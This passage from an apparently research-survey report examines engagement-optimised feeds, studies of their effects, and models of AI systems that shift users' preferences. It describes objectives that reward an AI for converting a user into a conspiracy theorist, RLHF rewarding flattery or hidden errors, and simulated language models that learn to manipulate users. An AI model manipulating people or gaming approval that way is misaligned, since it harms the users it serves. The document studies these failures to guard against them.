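Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, and system 1 as interfering with them. Their formula counts the second phase of a visit as a pure loss, however much the user enjoys it. A hedonist would count the enjoyment. If each item in that phase gives pleasure worth 0.5, then at p = 0.9 the net loss from the phase is 4.5 instead of 9, and the visit is worth 5.5 instead of 1. If the pleasure is worth 1, as much as the outside option, the user loses nothing by staying on. But there may be little pleasure to count, since Berridge's work shows that people can feel a strong pull toward something without enjoying it much.

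How harmful an impulse is also depends on what else the person could be doing. For someone stuck in a hospital waiting room with an outside option of 0.1, the same feed at p = 0.9 is worth 13.6. The person's purpose matters too. Shirali points out that the singer who distracts a listener at work may be what that listener wants to hear when relaxing. A platform that had learned to treat the singer as a temptation would then withhold something good.

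Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic, because they think every platform has to choose which of a user's two selves to serve. They suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement, and argue that people would always choose theirs, because the self making the choice is the self their system serves. But this argument depends on when the platform asks. The same people might answer differently at midnight with a video already playing, and the earlier answer takes priority only if we assume that system 2 is the real self.

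Plans can be mistaken as well. Someone may fill a watchlist with documentaries out of guilt, or because they want to be the kind of person who watches them. If they work all day and plan to study every evening, an unplanned hour of comedy may be the only rest they get. Asking whether they are glad of the hour the next day, knowing what they gave up for it, would be a better test than asking which system chose it. This test is imperfect too, because people can feel guilty about harmless pleasures or fail to notice what a habit has displaced.

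Considered preferences can also conflict with each other. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the news that draws engagement from the news an ideal feed would put first. But they had to trade trustworthiness against relevance, and they judged the balance of the whole feed instead of scoring each post. A platform that ignored all its users' impulses would still need to know how much relevance they would give up for a more trustworthy feed.

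## What measurements of real social media feeds show

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how a platform could increase engagement while leaving its users worse off. Researchers have tested whether real platforms do this by comparing the feeds people get with alternative feeds, and by comparing people's usual use of feeds with reduced use.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Twitter let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of tweets from the accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each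 person's algorithmic feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 SD puts the average tweet from the ranked feed above about 69% of those from the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.05 SD puts it above about 52%.

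| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility toward political opponents (both +0.24 SD). Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD). Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms and keep the versions that bring people back.

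Overall, engagement ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted. On politics it did worse than date order, even though Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed. The ratings are better evidence of a failure than the anger is, since people may want to read about things that make them angry.

The audit covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. Wanting to see a tweet is also a stated preference, which can differ from what is good for the person.

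### A feed ranked by stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either party.

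This finding complicates the idea that people favor their own group on impulse and would do so less on reflection. According to Milli and colleagues, earlier research on Facebook supported that idea for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. Political loyalty may be more deliberate. If so, an assistant that asked people what they wanted to read could give them a calmer but more one-sided picture of politics.

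When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets with equal scores by putting the less hostile ones first, hostility toward opponents fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. But this rule adds a goal that the researchers chose. The feed was also only a simulation, built from a small pool in which half the tweets had been selected for their predicted engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

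### Paying people to use less

Ratings of single tweets do not show whether people would be better off spending less time on a platform. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media use, so their figures include some ordinary browsing.

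For three weeks, one group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

Another group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. They weren't paid to use the limits, but 89% did, and their app use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they expected to be tempted.

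Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so a time limit that suits one user could be pointless or annoying for another. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), also found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. This counts against the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that users correctly predict the effect of their own impulses.

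The benefits of cutting down were modest. The payments raised an index of self-reported well-being by 0.09 SD, roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy. The time limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

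Leaving a platform completely had effects of similar size. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Gentzkow and other economists, found that deactivating Facebook for four weeks raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD. A later study, which Allcott and colleagues also summarise, found a gain of about 0.05 SD from an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram.

Allcott and colleagues estimate the welfare loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is under 30 cents for each hour of excess use and about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform provides its American users with between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year. On these figures, people can use a product far more than they would like and still be better off having it.

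The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, which took place early in the pandemic and before short videos spread across most platforms. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the results to match the national population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased. However, the researchers had guided participants through setting limits that matched their own goals. An app that merely offered the feature would probably have reduced use less.

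### Platforms that users would rather nobody had

Researchers often estimate a platform's value from how much money a person would need to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show that this amount can change completely if other people leave too. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers showed they would accept it.

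| Four-week arrangement | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves, and researchers ask the other participants on campus to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred the shutdown. Students who did not use the platforms favored it even more, which suggests that other people's use makes them worse off. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform that they wanted shut down for themselves and their friends, the most common answer was fear of missing out, the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

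A student can think carefully, decide to use TikTok, stick to that plan exactly and still wish the platform did not exist, which makes this different from a lapse of self-control. An assistant that considered only this student's options would, on average, be right to advise staying, because the student would lose $55 worth of value by leaving while others stayed. The shutdown they would pay for requires other people to act too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues' original paper (2025), finds that TikTok and Instagram benefit these students by the standard measure but harm them once the effects on non-users are included.

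The size of the harm is uncertain. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60% would pay to shut it down on campus. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without it (57%) than would pay (46%). A four-week break on one campus differs from a world without the platform, which may explain part of the gap. Students also depend on campus social life more than most adults do. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students wanted a world without it.

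### What happened when platforms changed their signals

Platforms have tried objectives other than raw engagement. Much of the evidence comes from company statements and leaked documents. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected these after a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but that retention (how many people keep using the platform) rose in the long run.

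YouTube later added satisfaction surveys. One used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", because most people choose one of the top two answers on an ordinary five-point scale. Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Such predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

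Short and long tests of the same change can give opposite results. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it was higher than in a comparison group that still had the old ranking. Facebook made the opposite kind of change, removing some measures of quality, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month their activity had risen by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years it was lower than other users'. Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily reject a change that would keep more users in the long run.

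Higher retention does not prove that users are better off. People may come back out of habit, as in Agarwal and colleagues' model, or because they fear missing out, as many students did in Bursztyn and colleagues' study.

In 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to posts likely to start conversations among friends and family. In a test against users who kept the old ranking, the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being after six months. A comment can be part of a friendly exchange or an angry argument, and in 2021 the company stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

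Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They warn against concluding that feeds have no effect on well-being. A 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and an experiment on individual users misses any change in what publishers and other people post.

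Surveys also leave part of the decision to the platform, which chooses the question. People answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Settings give users more direct control, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use any besides choosing whom to follow. According to a Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when it was on by default.

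### Experiments with re-ranked feeds

Returning people to a chronological feed reduces the time they spend on a platform but does not reliably improve what they see. In a 2020 experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers gave users a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of views of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual ranking also included measures of quality. The researchers found no effect on political polarization.

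*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why turning an algorithm off might have so little effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged (+0.14 SD), and their views on policy and current events became more conservative (+0.12 SD). Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed changed neither significantly. Neither switch affected well-being or affective polarization, which is hostility toward supporters of the other party.

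The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. A chronological feed therefore doesn't show what someone would have chosen without the algorithm. Twitter's algorithm had probably also influenced whom Milli and colleagues' participants followed, so their comparison has the same limitation. However, some of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off could come from differences between the people in each group. Only 24% of participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who choose it may respond differently from those who keep the default.

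Other researchers have kept the algorithmic feed and changed the position of particular posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more for others. Participants saw an unaltered feed for three days, then the altered feed for a week.

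Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 in the first group, and both rose by about the same amounts in the second. After the experiment, neither group differed significantly from its control group in the emotions they remembered feeling on social media that week. A less hostile feed improved people's mood while they were reading it, but there is no evidence that the improvement lasted.

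The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which describes the version published in 2025, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested re-ranking for longer and on more platforms. For up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of some of the study's 9,386 participants. Two of the five designs promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts that defied political stereotypes, a fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both parties,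 and the fifth added news from credible sources.

Taken together, the designs reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The effect is very small, and polarization was only one of ten main outcomes, but all five designs moved it in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. People with the altered feeds spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, reports that the team cannot explain the difference, and speculates that X's usual feed had become so infuriating that the altered one came as a relief. If so, the outrage in X's usual feed was reducing the time people spent there.

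The designs had no measurable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). The designs that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of this decline, perhaps because they replaced posts that people valued. The design that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening people's experience. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on computers, although most people use social media on their phones. They also could not measure how people's posting would change if a whole platform changed its ranking.

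These designs aimed to improve relations between political groups, a different goal from giving each user what they want or what is good for them. Several members of the team are building tools that will let people on Bluesky, another social network, choose or create such feeds, according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If Bluesky's users are like those of the older platforms, most will keep the default feed.

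## When the assistant can change what a person wants

X's algorithm had a lasting effect on whom people followed, so what it had already shown them partly shaped what they later chose to read. An assistant that talks to someone every day has many more opportunities to influence their later choices. If its objective is the person's satisfaction, changing what satisfies them may be the easiest way to raise its score. In the snack example, it could soothe the person's worries about their health until they no longer cared about the January rule.

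In most assistance games, the person's preferences are fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four co-authors drop that assumption and ask which preferences an AI should serve when a person's preferences change.

### A person with several reward functions

The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has only one reward function. The paper extends it to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which the person has several reward functions and the AI's actions can affect which one is active. Its parts are:

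- the external situation, s
- the person's cognitive state, θ, meaning everything in their mind that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the AI's action, a
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state
- a family of reward functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), which give the score that a person in state θ would assign to an event

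Each of these reward functions is whatever the best available method would learn from the person in that state of mind, including their cravings and mistakes. They are not the innate disposition that Butlin discusses. A person can also have views about times when they will think differently. Someone who is sober now may want a friend to take their car keys if they get drunk later, whatever they say at the time.

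In the model, the AI already knows all the reward functions and how its actions change them, so any remaining problems do not come from ignorance about what people want.

### How Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to or stays in his ordinary state of mind. Bob scores the AI's actions as follows.

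| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, even when he would believe it, while conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to, so no policy is best by both sets of scores.

One apparently fair solution is to let Bob judge each moment as he experiences it and then add up the scores. The paper calls this real-time reward. Over H steps, starting from ordinary Bob, the totals are:

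doing nothing = 10H

showing conspiracy theories = −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

| Steps | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, because his objection counts only once and his later approval counts at every step.

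A score of −10,000 instead of −100 might better reflect how strongly Bob objects, but converting him would still be the best policy over 113 steps or more. Ordinary Bob could protect himself only by making his score more negative whenever the horizon got longer. Conspiracy-theorist Bob could then respond by inflating his own scores, and the two would never settle on a figure. The paper compares this to strategic voting.

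Maximizing real-time reward can even go against a preference that every version of the person shares. In another of the paper's examples, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions would rather the AI did nothing. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, but influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the influenced person scores both options higher. Adding the scores assumes that a point from one version equals a point from the other, which is hard to justify if influence has changed how generously the person scores.

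### Influence incentives and long horizons

To say that an AI has influenced someone, we need to know how they would have changed without it. The paper compares each policy with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every best policy π*,

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Maximising the objective will change how the person's states of mind develop, compared with inaction. This comparison can be difficult to apply. A news feed, for example, has to display something, and the paper's choice of what counts as inaction for a feed is, by its own account, somewhat arbitrary.

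The definition covers good teaching as well as brainwashing, and it includes side effects. An AI rewarded only for acting at random would have an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) ties incentives more closely to training by defining a behaviour as incentivised if it increases the reward the system receives. It treats incentives as one of four aspects of manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. An influence incentive is therefore a reason to look for manipulation, but it does not prove that any has taken place.

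The paper proves that long horizons create such incentives under a fairly weak condition. The theorem concerns a person with two possible states of mind, whom the AI can move from the first to the second but not back. Every action has a certain outcome. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(π₀, without the change) > ε

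for a positive number ε, where π₀ ranges over all policies that never change the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive over every sufficiently long horizon. The changed person supplies the scores in the first term, and the unchanged person supplies those in the second.

The proof works because the loss from changing someone happens once, while the gain accumulates. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 with conversion and 10 without. Compared with inaction, converting him loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later step, so the total is higher from the third step on. The theorem applies whether the change is good or bad, so it would also cover a music teacher whose pupil comes to love practising.

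### Why a shorter horizon is only a partial fix

A designer might respond by making the AI short-sighted, which helps in two ways. An AI trained over three steps cannot learn a plan that takes ten, such as slowly talking someone out of their friendships. And some influence that it could carry out will not bring enough reward in time to be worthwhile, as with Bob over one or two steps.

But an AI with a short horizon can also overlook the later harm from its influence. The paper's third example is a user who enjoys clickbait at first, becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and then gets less from them. Suppose a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8. After clickbait, they score the next item at 1, whatever it is, and a news story restores their trust. An AI that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. One that looks two steps ahead chooses news first, because news followed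 by clickbait totals 13, while clickbait followed by news totals 9. If it makes a new plan at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and serves only news. If it knows that the interaction will end after two steps, it finishes with clickbait, because there are no later scores for the lost trust to lower.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system with a horizon long enough to account for clickbait's drawbacks may also learn that compulsive habits are profitable. Designers would have to find out, for each product, which kinds of influence a given horizon encourages. The paper even constructs an artificial case in which influence is the best policy whenever the horizon is an odd number of steps, but never when it is even.

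It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016 YouTube selected each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. The system chose only the next video, but the prediction depended on what the user and the system would do afterwards. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on data from its own recommendations, it moves toward the policy that a system designed to optimise over a long horizon would learn. This argument depends on accurate predictions and stable user behaviour, so real systems may fall well short of that policy. Still, a company could mistakenly believe that its recommender optimises only for the short term.

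### Derek and the preferences he started with

If the problem is that the AI counts the scores of a converted Bob, it could let ordinary Bob judge everything. A company might do this by learning a user's preferences at the start and then training an assistant to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. This would protect Bob if the company learned his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist. If he already was one, the best policy by those preferences would be to keep him one, and to convert him again if he lost interest. Asking him periodically whether his preferences had changed would not help, because he would keep giving the same answer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a new patient's preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

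An AI that ignores changes in a person's preferences can still have an influence incentive, meaning an incentive to cause those changes. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will still make him a poet and keep him one, because its objective gives no weight to his new preferences.

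In a less likely example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. An assistant can get him to two units by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By his original standard, his score rises from −1 to 0. By his new standard it is −5, because he is worried and still misses his target.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

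The paper compares eight objectives. Most add up scores over time but differ in which cognitive state supplies the scores. Real-time reward uses the state at each moment, θ_t, initial reward uses θ₀ throughout, and final reward uses θ_H, the state at the end. Under the last objective in the table, a policy must be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the person the AI could bring about scores it at least as highly as inaction. It must also be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

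| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails | Similar existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Favours turning people into those who give higher scores | Recommenders trained for long-term engagement |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | RLHF, where raters judge a finished answer |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, or satisfies them at the later person's expense | Learning preferences once, then training over long conversations |
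| Natural-shift | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out improving on that path, and can still encourage influence | Recommenders penalised for changing preferences |
| Constrained | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows only inaction | None (new in the paper) |
| Myopic | The person now, about the next step only | Overlooks later harm and makes the AI less capable | Most deployed recommenders; RLHF, if each answer is one step |
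| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it may change the person | Methods that correct for cognitive biases |
| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction | None (new in the paper) |

RLHF appears twice because the comparison depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater judges the whole answer in the state of mind it produced, so flattering the rater or hiding errors can raise the rating. If each answer is a step, the chatbot is trained only to get a good rating for its next answer. All these comparisons are approximate. They assume, for example, that the AI can work out a user's state of mind from the conversation and that different people change in the same ways. Without those assumptions, a company that trains on many people's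 ratings gets a mixture of judgments from different people in different moods, which matches none of their considered views.

The next table shows the best policy under each objective for the three main examples, which start with an ordinary Bob, an ambitious Derek and a trusting reader.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
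| Final | Convert him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen version | Depends on the chosen version | Depends on the chosen version |
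| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward produces the strangest plan for Derek. The assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. He then becomes ambitious again and approves of the period he hated. With Bob, final reward favours conversion even when there is only one step, because only the converted Bob's judgment counts.

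Only the constrained objective and the last one do well in all three cases, mostly by requiring the AI not to act. The last one can sometimes permit action. Taylor, another of the paper's characters, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forbidding any. His test requires the person to think the nudge beneficial both before and after it. An earlier test required only that people judge themselves better off afterwards, and Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement.

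Unanimity is a strong safeguard, but it would still let the assistant frighten the man into drinking more water. Every version of him would rather he drank two units than one. Each version's score includes its own level of anxiety, which stays the same however much he drinks, so none of them counts the extra anxiety against the plan.

### Reward signals, welfare and the idealised self

Real-time reward corresponds to engagement as it happens, final reward to approval given afterwards, and myopic reward to approval of the next answer. All three represent what this report calls reward signals. The constrained objective still maximises a signal, but limits what the AI may do to raise it. Initial reward and natural-shift reward represent a person's preferences before the AI has affected them. Those preferences may or may not be good for the person. The requirement of unambiguous desirability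 tests for harm, as judged by the person's possible selves.

Welfare fits most naturally in the privileged objective. A designer could privilege the person's informed preferences. The paper's examples of this approach include coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should serve what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. The philosopher Roderick Firth's related theory appeals to an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything.

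Designers cannot question this idealised person, so they would have to guess which of the real person's preferences are mistakes. Even if they guessed correctly, the assistant would push the real Derek into a life he hated if the idealised Derek still wanted to write poetry. That might be good for him on a desire theory of welfare, but a hedonist would say that the assistant should have favoured the real Derek over the idealised one.

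Mathematics alone cannot settle this choice. Suppose Diana is scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100, and would want nudges even on days when she felt tired. Bob's numbers are exactly the same, so any objective that uses only the scores and transitions has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would think it fine to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, because of facts that the model omits, such as whether the new state of mind rests on false beliefs. A designer could add more facts, but would first have to decide which ones matter.

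Using a single reward function that treats the person's state of mind as part of the situation doesn't help either. If the function scores moments by the person's state of mind at the time, it is the same as real-time reward. Otherwise, the designer still has to decide how to score them.

### Penalising changes in a simulated recommender

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a practical compromise in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a recommender to pursue engagement while penalising changes in users' preferences that the researchers had not marked as safe. They used simulated people because they needed to know users' true preferences to check the results.

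Each simulated user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users chose items much as in the Boltzmann model, and their preferences drifted toward those they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users also chose less randomly when their preferences were in either of two regions of the circle. A recommender could get more engagement from predictable users, so it had an incentive to shift preferences into those regions.

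Carroll and colleagues gave the chosen items three scores, based on the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of all three scores. If it changed someone's tastes and then satisfied the new ones, it gained on the first score but usually lost on the other two.

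| Score | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender drove users toward one region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to their initial and natural ones.

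Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the ordinary long-horizon recommender, which a company would notice. The penalised recommender's high sum is also unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The result shows that such a penalty can work in a simulation, but not that the sum measures what is good for people.

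A real platform could not observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from about 7,500 histories of what users had seen and chosen. When recommenders were trained against this model, the penalised one again scored higher, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A platform that relied on such a model could choose the better of these two systems and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

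Because the researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would manipulate people, it cannot show how often real recommenders do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found some evidence in other simulations that language models learn to manipulate users when training rewards them for users' approval. The "natural" standard is also doubtful. A random feed removes the recommender's control, but few people would choose one as the best environment for forming their tastes.

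### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences, because people form preferences partly through the tools they use. They think that requiring unambiguous desirability would usually lead to inaction. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, an AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, which includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, but only within limits on how it may change the person. They propose five:

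- Inner coherence: the AI may not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person must not regret too much of what happened when they look back from the end of the period.
- Bounded influence: there is a limit on how far, and how fast, the AI may move someone's preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone.
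- Epistemic integrity: the AI may not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The proposal also separates the AI's actions from its designers' decisions about how it can present information and ask questions. A company would then be responsible for a confirmation button or an endless feed even if the AI had not chosen it.

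Unlike the eight objectives, epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. It would also stop the assistant from exaggerating the dangers of dehydration. Reflective endorsement would protect Derek from an assistant that kept him a poet to the end, since he would regret it.

But reflective endorsement does not protect Bob, because it relies on the judgement of his final self, who is glad to be a conspiracy theorist. Final reward has the same weakness. Epistemic integrity would not help either when influence changes a person's tastes without changing their beliefs. Suppose an assistant gradually teaches someone to prefer its company to that of their friends. They have no false beliefs, they endorse the result, and once their values have changed to match their habits, they feel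 no inner conflict. Only the limit on influence and the preference for open options could then give us grounds to object to what the assistant did.

Bounded influence depends heavily on how the designer measures it. Kanwal and Tran compare the average preferences that an AI would produce with the average under some baseline:

Σ d(E[θ_t with the AI], E[θ_t under the baseline]) ≤ B

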